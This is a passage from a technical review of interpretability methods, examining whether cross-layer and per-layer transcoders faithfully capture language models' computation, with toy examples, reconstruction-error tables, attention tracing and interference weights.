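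*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) found that blocks described the activations of vision models more efficiently than single directions did. In the image model InceptionV1, the well-known curve-detecting neurons all read from one continuous structure, which the blocks recovered. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) extends the method with information about the objects in an image, and shows a block that responds to baseball gloves in six pictures.

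Using blocks in a replacement model would require further changes, because a transcoder has to predict an MLP's output, while these methods reconstruct activations. The connection between two features is now a single number multiplied by an activation, but between two blocks with three coordinates each it would be a table of nine numbers. This would make each edge in a graph harder to read, although the graph would have fewer nodes.

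Blocks can keep together the values of a quantity that varies smoothly, such as a character count. But the contexts in which a model writes "during" may not form a curve or any other simple shape, and if they don't, a block has no advantage over a list of separate features.

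## Can a replacement model give the right output by a different route?

Splitting makes a mechanism harder to read, but the narrow features may still match steps the original model takes. A more serious problem is that a replacement model can reach the same answer through different steps. A pattern researchers expect can then be missing from the graph even though the original model contains it.

Matching outputs can't rule out a different route, though researchers sometimes argue as if they could. Two sorting programs can return the same list even if one swaps neighbours and the other repeatedly picks out the smallest item. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory* (2026) found no circuits it calls extractive in its smallest model, which has 0.6 billion parameters. It ruled out poor transcoders as the reason because the replacement model chose the same next token as the original 98.7% of the time.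 That conclusion may be correct, but agreement on the next token tests only the end of the computation.

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, argues that this problem began with transcoders. A sparse autoencoder describes what a layer's activations contain, so an awkward choice of features makes the description harder to use but doesn't misrepresent a computation. A transcoder also describes how an MLP computes its output from its input, and this description can be wrong even when every feature has a clear meaning and the reconstruction error is low.

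A transcoder has to match the MLP outputs at every layer, which gives some protection against it reaching the right output by a different route. Olah compares this to requiring two sorting programs to have the same memory contents after every step, which probably forces them to be the same program. CLTs weaken this protection because a feature that reads at layer 1 can help predict the output of layer 10, which the original model may have computed using all the layers in between.

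### A two-step calculation that became one step

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 paper by Lange and colleagues, demonstrates this with a network whose weights the researchers set by hand. It takes four inputs, each +1 for true or −1 for false, and computes

$$(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d)$$

XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The first layer has four neurons:

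$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

Neuron $e$ gives 1 when $a$ is true and $b$ is false, and $f$ gives 1 in the reverse case. Neurons $g$ and $h$ do the same for $c$ and $d$. The second layer has one neuron, which combines the results:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

Each true XOR contributes 1 to the sum, so $i$ is 1 only when both are true. For the input (1, −1, 1, 1), $e$ is 1, the other three neurons are 0, and $i$ is 0. If $d$ changes to −1, $g$ becomes 1 and so does $i$. The four inputs and the five results each have their own direction in the residual stream, so superposition does not affect what follows.

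The researchers trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly, but none of its second-layer features fired. Eight first-layer features worked as a lookup table. Four of them correspond to the four inputs that make the whole expression true, and they raise the second-layer output. The other four each detect that one of the XORs is false and lower that output, which cancels the response of the first four wherever the answer should be false. Each true case activates one feature, and every other input activates two or three.

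An attribution graph built from this CLT would show first-layer features producing the answer directly. It would not show that the network first computes the two XORs and then combines them. But the network depends on that second step, because cutting the connection between the layers breaks it.

Per-layer transcoders trained on the same network did recover the step. Their second-layer features read only the directions of $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, and fired only when the answer was true.

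### Why a shortcut can be cheap

The sparsity penalty can favour a lookup table, as counting active features shows. A faithful dictionary could copy the five neurons. Each is active on 4 of the 16 inputs, so the average number of active features per input is 5 × 4/16 = 1.25.

Now consider a table with one feature for each of the 12 inputs that make at least one XOR true. For example, the feature

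$$\text{ReLU}(a - b + c - d - 3)$$

gives 1 for the input (1, −1, 1, −1) and 0 for the other 15. It can write the correct values of $e$ and $g$ to the first layer and of $i$ to the second. On the remaining four inputs, every neuron gives 0 and no feature has to fire. The average is now 12/16 = 0.75. (Both counts assume that the outputs keep their original scale, whereas the experiment standardised them.)

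| Dictionary | Features that ever fire | Of these, in the second layer | Average number active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the five neurons | 5 | 1 | 1.25 |
| One feature per input | 12 | 0 | 0.75 |
| The trained CLT | 8 | 0 | about 2 |

Half of the saving comes from describing a whole input with one first-layer feature, which a per-layer transcoder could also do. The other half is specific to CLTs, because a CLT can produce $i$ with a feature that is already active, while a per-layer transcoder needs another active feature in the second layer. The trained CLT is less sparse than either of these hand-made dictionaries, so the count shows that the penalty can reward a shortcut but doesn't explain why training produced this one.

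Anthropic's penalty increases with decoder length, so writing to more layers adds to it. But the formula joins all of a feature's decoder vectors into one long vector before measuring the length. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of $N$ layers, the joined vector has length $\sqrt{N}$. For four layers this is 2, while four separate features that each write to one layer have a total length of 4.

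The tanh in the penalty further reduces how much the extra layers add to it. Suppose the quantity inside the tanh is 2 for some feature, so its penalty is tanh(2) ≈ 0.96. Doubling the length of the feature's decoder raises the penalty to tanh(4) ≈ 0.999, an increase of less than 0.04. Adding a second feature like the first would increase the total penalty by another 0.96.

Lange and colleagues suggest measuring the length of each layer's decoder vector separately and adding up the lengths, so that a feature writing to four layers is penalized as much as four single-layer features. They considered this the most promising fix but had not tried it. Anthropic had used a similar sum for crosscoders, as an earlier update on its Transformer Circuits Thread describes. Hansen, who had tried it on CLTs for Qwen 3, replied that it made little difference to how the active features were spread over the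 layers. It also gave the decoders a wider range of lengths, which made the constant inside the tanh harder to set. The tanh could be the reason for the weak result, because once the penalty has flattened out, a longer decoder adds almost nothing to it, however the length is measured.

It is also unclear how far the argument extends beyond small examples. A table can cover 16 inputs, but a language model has far too many possible inputs to list. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that sharing intermediate steps may then be the only way for a dictionary of realistic size to reconstruct the outputs well.

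### A feature for one repeated input

A transcoder can use the wrong mechanism even within a single layer. Olah's toy model replaces every number in a list with its absolute value, using two neurons per number:

$$y_i = |x_i| = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

Each input number is either 0 or a random value between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on lists of these numbers with a tanh sparsity penalty recovers the two units for each number almost exactly. With a standard penalty on the size of the activations, it uses its spare features for duplicates and gives a messier result.

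Olah then made a single list appear over and over in the training data:

$$p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$$

This was enough to change what the transcoder learned. Alongside features for individual numbers, it now had a "datapoint feature" that recognises $p$ and writes $p$:

$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

The network processes $p$ like any other list, so the transcoder had memorised something the network had not. The features for the first three numbers also turned away from their original directions, so they no longer fired on $p$, which resembles absorption.

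The sparsity penalty again explains why the transcoder learns a datapoint feature. The datapoint feature handles $p$ with one active unit instead of the three that the correct mechanism needs. If $p$ makes up 5% of the data, the transcoder activates 2 × 0.05 = 0.1 fewer features per input on average. Olah found that repetition and a sparsity penalty were both necessary, and that their product determined whether a datapoint feature formed. This fits the calculation, because the reduction in the loss is proportional to both.

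A datapoint feature can reconstruct $p$ perfectly but respond differently from the network when $p$ changes slightly. Suppose the feature has $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, so that its activation is $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$. On $p$ its activation is 1, and the first three outputs are (1, 1, 1), which match the network's. If $x_1$ falls to 0.9, the network's outputs are (0.9, 1, 1), but the feature's are (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). The feature's second output has changed with $x_1$, though it should not depend on $x_1$.

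The Jacobian, a table of how strongly each output responds to a small change in each input, captures this. For the first three numbers near $p$, the Jacobians of the network and of the datapoint feature are

$$J_{\text{network}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{datapoint}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Olah's remedy is to penalise the difference between the two Jacobians during training. Computing them in full would be very expensive for a real MLP, so the method compares how they act on random vectors $v$:

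$$\mathbb{E}_v \left\| J_{\text{MLP}}\,v - J_{\text{transcoder}}\,v \right\|^2$$

This removed the datapoint feature, although the features for the first three numbers remained slightly rotated.

Even with Jacobian matching, a transcoder could improve its match without describing the mechanism. It could learn features with very large weights and very negative biases, which are barely active but still have steep slopes. The tanh penalty only partly discourages such features. Olah also doubts that a perfect match is desirable when a model uses superposition. If a concept is spread over ten neurons, the Jacobian should have one large component for that concept and nine small ones for other things those neurons help to represent. A good transcoder should ignore the small ones. Olah describes the work as very preliminary and tested the remedy only on the toy model.

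### Early layers in GPT-2 and Gemma

The true steps of a real language model are unknown, so Lange and colleagues looked for a side effect of skipping them. If CLTs skip intermediate steps, their early features should compute things that the original model computes later.

They trained a CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 Small with matching settings, using 10,000 features per layer and 100 million tokens of text. The CLT often had more than three times as many active features in its first layer as in later layers, and the last layers had especially few. The per-layer transcoders had similar numbers of active features in every layer, so the model's activations alone do not explain the CLT's imbalance.

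They also built attribution graphs for Gemma-2-2B from memorised texts, hand-written prompts and ordinary sentences. For each graph, they added up the positive contributions to the most likely next token, from the earliest layer to the latest. The total grew steadily with per-layer transcoders, but nearly all of it came from the first two layers with the CLT. This comparison is less controlled than the one on GPT-2 because it used existing dictionaries that different groups had trained.

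Not every CLT has this imbalance. An appendix to the 2025 review of circuit research by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describes CLTs in which the number of active features generally rose with depth, then dropped sharply in the last few layers. The concentration in early layers may depend on details of training. Some concentration is still expected, because when a CLT represents a repeated signal with a single feature, that feature counts only towards the layer it reads from.

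### The path from Copenhagen to Denmark

In many models, the norm of the residual stream grows from layer to layer, so a model has to keep amplifying a piece of information to stop later additions from drowning it out. Ameisen and colleagues gave their 18-layer model the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which it completes with "Denmark". In the graph from per-layer transcoders, this amplification appeared as a path of seven steps made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) replaced them all with features in layer 1. The average path from the prompt to the output was 2.3 steps long with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders.

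The shorter graph is easier to read and less fragile. If a per-layer transcoder lacks the Copenhagen feature at just one layer, a researcher can't trace the chain any further back.

Besides repetition, the longer graph showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other through later layers. The CLT's graph cannot show this interaction. Ameisen and colleagues write that the CLT is unfaithful here if the original model also works this way, but they did not establish whether the original model does.

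Lange and colleagues propose two ways to tell amplification from a calculation with several steps. One is to compare the directions in which the layers write. If a later layer's direction is nearly perpendicular to the earlier one's, the later layer is computing something new. The other is to block what the earlier layer passes to the later one. The behaviour should persist if both layers add to the same signal independently, but fail if the later layer needs the earlier result. Removing a whole neuron is less informative because it would interfere with the behaviour in both cases.

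### Two explanations of a software licence

The choice of transcoder can change the explanation of what a model is doing, as well as the number of steps in that explanation. The MIT licence, a standard text attached to much free software, contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". Gemma-2-2B predicts "sell" after "and/or" with near certainty. Lange and colleagues asked whether the model only recites the licence from memory or also uses its general knowledge of grammar.

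In the graph from per-layer transcoders, two groups of features combine to produce the answer. One promotes forms of "sell", including "sold" and "selling". The other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more such verbs. On this account, much of the answer comes from general grammar, and memory of the licence adds a correction.

The CLT's graph also has a feature for saying "sell", plus one that fires on exactly the commas in this list of verbs. Both connect mainly to features in the first two layers, which identify individual tokens or fire on almost everything. This looks like pure memorisation. The researchers found no counterpart to the present-tense group.

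The researchers then tested whether the present-tense features were specific to the licence. The features activated in the expected places on 11 of 20 new prompts with lists of present-tense verbs, and on none of 20 control prompts. Steering the features in the negative direction made the model predict "selling" instead of "sell". Similar steering on a licence they had invented also pushed the model towards forms such as "publishing".

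The activation test is good evidence that the features respond to something more general than the MIT licence. The steering test is weaker evidence, because steering against a direction that promotes present-tense verbs should make those verbs less likely even if the model doesn't normally use that direction. The researchers accept that the CLT could be right about this prompt and that the intermediate step could be an artifact of the per-layer transcoders.

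A reader suggested that the CLT might have missed just one feature in this case. Lange answered that this was the point of the example, since if the argument is right, CLTs should miss features in the middle layers. A single prompt chosen as an illustration can't show how often that happens. Olah's toy model suggests another reason for caution, because a transcoder can memorise a repeated input by itself, and the licence is repeated text. Lange also reported that CLTs reproduce memorised sequences badly, although these should be the simplest case, and could not yet explain why.

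Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for the problem in the weights of two open CLTs, for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. For every feature, they calculated the share of its output that goes to later layers. The larger this share, the less the feature's encoder resembled that of any single neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93 across layers and models. In per-layer transcoders, features that match neurons account for nearly all of the agreement with the MLP's Jacobian, so Shabalin and Piotrowski read the result as preliminary evidence that cross-layer connections are unfaithful. But a concept that several layers compute together would also need a cross-layer feature, and that feature would have no reason to match a single neuron.

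### Changing both models and comparing the results

Interventions test mechanisms more directly than examining outputs or weights does. Ameisen and colleagues first checked whether their graphs predict which features influence which others. For 20 prompts, they switched off each feature in the graph and measured how much the later features changed in the original model. The predicted influences and measured effects had a Spearman (rank) correlation of 0.72. Few pairs of features had a strong predicted influence but no measured effect, or the reverse. Some of this agreement is built in because the comparison includes direct effects, which are nearly guaranteed.

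They also tested the local replacement model as a whole. They made the same change to the residual stream of both models at one token, kept attention frozen in both, and compared the resulting changes layer by layer. One layer later, the two changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Even if the replacement model got the size of the change exactly right for its direction, a cosine similarity of 0.8 would leave an error of

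$$1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$$

So at this point, most of the error comes from the direction.

The errors compound over further layers. The direction of the change gradually becomes less accurate, and its size can be badly wrong, especially with larger CLTs. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation causes the errors in size. The original model rescales its residual stream, but the local replacement model cannot adjust the scale to a new input.

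This test can detect the kind of shortcut that appeared in the Boolean network. Suppose both XORs are true ($e = g = 1$) and a researcher sets $e$ to 0 in the residual stream between the layers. In the original network, $i$ falls from 1 to 0, but a CLT that has already written the answer from the first layer would still give 1.

If CLTs took many more shortcuts than per-layer transcoders, they should therefore do clearly worse on such tests. In the 18-layer model, the two were about equally accurate in direction. The per-layer transcoders had a smaller squared error after one layer, but the errors of the largest per-layer transcoders then grew slightly faster. These results don't suggest that cross-layer connections make CLTs much less faithful overall, although an average over many changes could hide large differences on particular prompts.

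Cross-layer features are hard to test individually. Suppose a feature writes to layers 2 and 3, and in the original model the signal at layer 2 causes the signal at layer 3. Adding the feature's vectors at both layers would count its effect twice. To avoid this, Ameisen and colleagues compute the changed MLP outputs once and hold them fixed up to a chosen layer. This overwrites any knock-on effects that would have occurred before that layer. In their case studies, they usually tried several layers, used the one with the largest effect, and changed whole supernodes at once. Their successful interventions therefore support the broad outline of a mechanism better than its individual steps.

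Redundancy adds to the difficulty. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) reports that in CLTs for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, removing a single feature usually had no effect. On average, only about 185 features in Gemma and 255 in Llama made any difference when removed alone. A feature whose removal has no effect may still be part of a mechanism that has a backup.

### Does the route matter if the answers are right?

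One reader of the Boolean example thought it would be more convincing if the CLT gave wrong outputs on some new inputs. In this reader's view, unfaithfulness matters only insofar as it leads to wrong predictions about unfamiliar cases.

Such a case is easy to construct for the hand-made table of 12 features. Take the input $a = 1.5$, $b = -1$, $c = d = 1$, which lies outside the values used in training. In the network, $e$ is 1.5, so $i$ is 0.5. In the table, only the feature for (1, −1, 1, 1) fires. It reproduces $e$ correctly but writes nothing to the second layer, so the table's value for $i$ is 0.

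Lange liked the idea of testing new inputs but considered faithfulness a stronger requirement. For example, two systems could multiply every pair of numbers correctly but work differently, one using repeated addition and the other long multiplication.

Another reader pointed out that a one-layer network can compute the Boolean function, and asked why it would matter if a CLT also did it in one layer. Lange replied that a CLT is supposed to explain how the original network solves the task. That network takes two steps, so a one-layer description of it can't be faithful, even if its outputs are accurate.

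The right standard depends on what the graph is for. If it is only used to predict the model's answers, any mechanism that gives the right answers over the relevant range of inputs is acceptable. But the graph's steps must match the model's if someone wants to know whether the model works out an intermediate result, or where to intervene to change it.

### Training for the right steps

Training the whole replacement model to match the original's final predictions does not solve the problem, because it rewards the right answer by any route. The 2025 review reports an experiment of this kind on per-layer transcoders for GPT-2 with an added linear path. Fine-tuning reduced the KL divergence, a measure of how far the replacement model's predictions are from the original's, from 0.33 to 0.20. But the replacement score, which measures how much of the graphs is accounted for by features, fell slightly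 from 0.723 to 0.705.

Shabalin and Piotrowski instead initialized each feature's encoder to the direction that one of the model's own neurons reads, plus a little random noise, and then trained the transcoder as usual. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, this raised the share of features whose encoder had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with a neuron from 11% to 92%. Training also reached the same loss faster. The study measured faithfulness only through the Jacobian, so it is still untested whether these features respond to interventions in the same way as the original model.

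Lange and colleagues suggest two changes to CLTs, neither of which they had tested. The first is to let each feature write only to the next few layers, perhaps five. A feature could still skip a step within that range but could no longer jump from the first layer to the last. In a model with 80 layers, this would also cut the number of decoder vectors per feature from an average of about 40 to at most five, so training would take much less compute. The second is to reward features whose activations follow those of actual neurons.

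Per-layer transcoders have no cross-layer connections, but in the review's experiments on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, they generally had lower replacement scores than CLTs. On GPT-2, this was true even when both had the same number of parameters. The review lists as open questions why the connections help and what they correspond to in the original model.

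## How much of the original model's computation never appears as features?

Even features that match the model's own steps capture only part of its computation. Transcoders fail to reconstruct some of the MLPs' output, and an attribution graph doesn't show why attention heads attended where they did or why some features stayed inactive. Any of these gaps can hide the pattern a researcher is looking for.

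### Reconstruction error

Anthropic's largest CLT for its 18-layer model has 10 million features. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million but reconstructs its model less accurately. In the normalised errors below, 0% is a perfect match and 100% is about the error from always predicting the average output.

| Dictionary | Reconstruction error | L0 |
|---|---|---|
| CLT for Anthropic's 18-layer model | about 11.5% | 88 |
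| CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku | 21.7% | 235 |
| Open CLTs for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B | about 20–30% | "low sparsity levels" |
| Per-layer transcoders with a linear path, GPT-2 | 22.6% | not given |

The first two rows come from Ameisen and colleagues, the third from Draye and colleagues, and the last from the 2025 review of circuit research by Lindsey and colleagues. An average can hide large differences within one model. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies transcoders to image generators, reports errors of 4% to 23% for the part of FLUX.1 dev that processes the image, but less than 3% for the part that processes the text.

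The full replacement model for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. The test was fairly hard because Ameisen and colleagues used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The 98.7% agreement in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory* was measured on that study's own prompts, so we can't tell from the two figures which replacement model is better.

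An error of 11.5% can change half of the predictions partly because errors build up from layer to layer. Squared error also gives weight to whatever varies most in the activations, which may not be what matters most for the output. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes two experiments that separate variance from effect on the output. In one, the direction with the most variance had no effect on the output after the first token, yet an ordinary dictionary used 593 features to represent it. A dictionary trained on its effects on later layers and the output used two.

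The other experiment split each concept's vector into a component that the model's upcoming words are especially sensitive to and a remainder. The first component held only 6 to 7% of the variance. Swapping it for another concept's component put that concept among the model's five most likely outputs in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 5%. A dictionary could therefore miss the first component completely and still have a low reconstruction error, though the experiment doesn't show whether dictionaries do miss it.

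### Tracing influence back to the prompt

Two scores measure how much of a graph runs through features. Completeness asks, for each node, what share of its input comes from features or tokens instead of error nodes, and averages these shares with more weight on nodes that influence the output more. The replacement score follows influence all the way back from the output. Since error nodes have no inputs, every path traced backwards ends either at a token of the prompt or at an error node. If $T$ is the total influence of the tokens on the output and $E$ that of the error nodes, then

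$$\text{replacement score} = \frac{T}{T+E}$$

Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error node, and the feature gets 80% of its input from a token and 20% from another error node. Completeness is 0.8, because 80% of each node's input comes from a feature or token rather than an error node. But only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the output's input traces back to the token, so the replacement score is 0.64. Each additional step with an error node would lower the replacement score further.

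Ameisen and colleagues give both scores for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone".

| Transcoder | Completeness | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The two transcoders account for nearly the same share of each node's input, so most of the gap between their replacement scores probably comes from the difference in path length. A rough calculation using the average path lengths of 2.3 and 3.7 steps gives $0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60$ and $0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$, close to the actual scores.

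A CLT can raise its replacement score by skipping a step that the original model takes. The CLT that turned a two-step Boolean calculation into a lookup table would get a perfect score, because it had no reconstruction error.

Open CLTs now score well on both measures. Draye and colleagues report a replacement score of about 0.8 and completeness of 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Both models are much smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the prompts differ from Anthropic's.

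Better reconstruction doesn't always improve the scores. On GPT-2, Lindsey and colleagues found that adding a linear path to per-layer transcoders reduced reconstruction error but generally lowered the replacement score too, except in very sparse transcoders. The linear path also carries errors forward from earlier layers, which helps it match the MLP's output but doesn't count toward the replacement score. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) found a similar mismatch in SAEs. A dictionary that combined features for single tokens with features for whole conversational turns had a slightly higher error than one with only single-token features (0.167 against 0.162), yet it scored best on both completeness and replacement.

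### What pruning removes

Published scores usually describe the whole graph, but people read a pruned one. Lindsey and colleagues measure the loss by adding the output of each removed feature to the error node at the same layer and position. For the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", Ameisen and colleagues show how completeness falls as the graph becomes small enough to read:

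| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

For long prompts, some features never enter the graph. Hanna and Ameisen, for example, traced only the 7,500 most influential feature nodes to save memory.

For a given final graph size, Lindsey and colleagues got the best results by training a transcoder with 5 to 10 times as many active features as they wanted to keep, then pruning the rest. This worked better than training a sparser transcoder and pruning less. Pruning can take account of what matters on the prompt, whereas the sparsity penalty applies to all text.

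Published diagrams leave out still more. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score theirs because the diagrams omit necessary but uninteresting features, such as "this is a math problem" in the addition graph. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) does score its simplified graphs, but counts only features that belong to a named group. A feature missing from a published diagram may therefore have been left out by choice, and readers can check for it in the full graph.

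### When the path ends in an error node

Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware in scrambled letters, beginning "Write an office macro TAhT SEaRChEs fOS". The model refused, and the graph contained refusal features just before its answer. The researchers could not trace the refusal further back to find how the model had recognised the request, because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The reconstruction was probably poor because the text was very unlike what the CLT had seen in training. Safety researchers particularly want to understand unusual prompts like this.

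The problem also occurs with ordinary text. Lindsey and colleagues write that in many cases error nodes are "simply too prevalent" for them to trace the important circuits.

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) tested SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 to see whether their errors are just noise that a researcher could ignore. An SAE's error is a fixed function of the activation it reads, so it is always predictable in principle, but a simple linear map predicted a surprising amount of it. The map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector, depending on the SAE, and a similar method explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's size. Larger SAEs also had high error on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

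Engels and colleagues then separated the linearly predictable part of the error from the rest, which they call nonlinear error. The predictable part shrinks as SAEs grow, so they think it includes features that the SAE has not learned yet. In the middle layers they studied, the nonlinear part stayed about the same size at a given L0 as SAEs grew. If that trend continues, larger SAEs alone won't remove it. SAEs trained on the nonlinear part had worse reconstruction and less interpretable features than SAEs trained on the linear part.

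But the nonlinear part of the error still affects the model's predictions. Inserting either part into the forward pass made predictions worse, roughly in proportion to that part's size. A linear transformation of the SAE outputs from earlier layers also removed some of the nonlinear error, so part of what looks unexplained at one layer is related to features that SAEs at earlier layers had found.

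Earlier work suggested that SAE errors were unusually harmful, because they damaged predictions more than random changes of the same size. Engels and colleagues note that this difference disappeared when later researchers used more realistic random changes, taken from the difference between two real activations. The evidence that the errors have structure is therefore stronger than the evidence that they are especially harmful. All of this evidence comes from SAEs, and the proportions may differ for transcoders, whose errors also include parts of the MLP's computation that they failed to predict.

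### Why attention moved the information

Even perfect transcoders would leave the attention patterns unexplained, because attribution graphs treat them as fixed. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph shows "Sally" features on the earlier name leading directly to the answer, but not why the model attended to that word. Researchers already knew the likely reason from small models, where induction heads attend to a token that followed an earlier copy of the current one. Here the current token is "Aunt", and "Sally" followed the earlier "Aunt".

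The same problem arose with a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, where option B was 1945. In the graph, the answer "B" traced back to features for the letter B and for the text after it. Nothing in the graph showed how the model identified B as the correct answer.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, recover much of this missing step. A head's attention score, before the model compares positions, depends on the residual stream at the position that is looking ($x_q$) and the position it looks at ($x_k$). If each is a sum of feature activations $a$ times feature directions $v$, plus an error and a constant bias, the score splits into contributions from pairs of features:

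$$x_q^T W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_{i,j} a_i^{q}\, a_j^{k}\; v_i^T W_{QK}\, v_j \;+\; \text{terms with a bias or an error}$$

For each edge in the graph, the method also records how much each attention head contributed.

On the "Aunt Sally" text, one group of heads carries information from "Aunt" to the first "Sally", where features for the name of an aunt or uncle become active. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names, and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. To test this, Kamath and colleagues reduced the "name of aunt or uncle" features only where the heads used them to determine where to attend. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead.

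For the multiple-choice question, the important heads attended to "correct answer" features on option B, and moving those features to another option changed the model's choice. But error nodes again kept the researchers from tracing how the "correct answer" features arose. They had explained how the model selected the option marked correct, but only partly how it identified 1945 as the year the war ended.

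The method has limitations. Kamath and colleagues use SAEs on the residual stream, so the influences through MLPs are no longer linear and may be specific to one prompt. They also tried replacing attention layers with learned features, but the errors accumulated until error nodes dominated the graph. A head's attention to one position also depends on the scores at other positions, so the score for "Sally" alone doesn't explain why the head ignored the other words. The method computes scores for those words too, but someone has to search them by hand for the important ones.

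Open tools now also include attention features. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) combined transcoders with sparse attention units (Lorsa) and recovered a clear induction graph in a two-layer model. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers graphs with Lorsa units for Qwen3-1.7B, a much larger model.

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) changes the model instead, training GPT-2 further so that its heads attend to fewer positions. In the sparse model, 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads accounted for 90% of the attention behind an average edge. This makes its graphs easier to read, but they describe the retrained model, which may not work the same way as the original GPT-2.

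### Features that stay inactive

An attribution graph contains only features that are active on the prompt, but sometimes the important fact is that a feature was inactive. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are suppressed by features for familiar people and for questions with known answers. When the model invents an answer, a researcher needs to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive.

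Suppose a feature that promotes refusal has a threshold of 3. It receives 5 from features for a question about a person and −4 from a feature for a familiar name. Its total is 1, so it stays inactive, and the graph omits both the feature and the −4 input that kept it inactive. The "familiar name" feature may still appear elsewhere in the graph, but the graph won't show that it prevented a refusal.

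Ameisen and colleagues found these inactive features by comparing pairs of prompts, one about a known person such as Michael Jordan and one about an invented person such as Michael Batkin. They focused on features active on at least one prompt in each pair, and could then add the inactive features to the graph. This works if a researcher can think of the right comparison. Otherwise there are too many candidates, since only 235 of the CLT's 30 million features are active on an average token. One idea they suggest is to remove active features one at a time and see which inactive features switch on.

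### Links that no text uses

It would be useful to study connections across all prompts instead of one at a time. Leaving attention aside, the fixed strength of the link from feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ is the virtual weight

$$V_{st} = \Big\langle \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell},\; W_{\text{enc},t} \Big\rangle$$

Millions of features share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions, so most pairs overlap somewhat, even when they are unrelated. This overlap can create links that do nothing useful, called interference weights. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest links of a "say a game name" feature, many led to features with no clear connection to games. In a larger sample, a significant proportion of even the most extreme positive weights joined features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens. A clear feature can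 therefore look meaningless if someone tries to name it from its strongest links.

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, write that avoiding this problem was their main reason for studying attribution graphs. A graph for one prompt leaves out links between features that are not active together. To filter links across many prompts, Ameisen and colleagues multiply each virtual weight by a measure of how active the source is when the target is active:

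$$V_{st}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t\, a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\; V_{st}$$

TWERA stands for target-weighted expected residual attribution. Some made-up numbers show what it does:

| Link | Virtual weight | Source activity when target is active | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated features, never active together | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Related features, often active together | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Weak link from a very active source | 0.1 | 80 | 8 |
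| Source that always silences the target | −8 | 0 | 0 |

The correction removes the meaningless link in the top row, which is why the list for the "say a game name" feature became much easier to read. But it also moves a very weak link to the top because the two features it connects are often active together. And it removes the link that inhibits its target, although that link may be what keeps a "can't answer" feature inactive.

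In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) tested whether such links are useless. They trained a one-layer model and measured how removing individual links changed its predictions. The strongest direct link from the token "IN" promoted "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever that link affected the output, it made the prediction worse.

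Removing the 70% of links with the least effect on the output raised the model's loss by only 0.01, compared with a training loss of about 3.3. But about 100 million links remained, because writing out every link had turned 2.9 million parameters into 331 million. Many of the remaining links were helpful, and the researchers doubt that a better filter would leave a much simpler model. They think a simpler model will require a different set of units with fewer useful links.

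### Absent from the graph or absent from the model?

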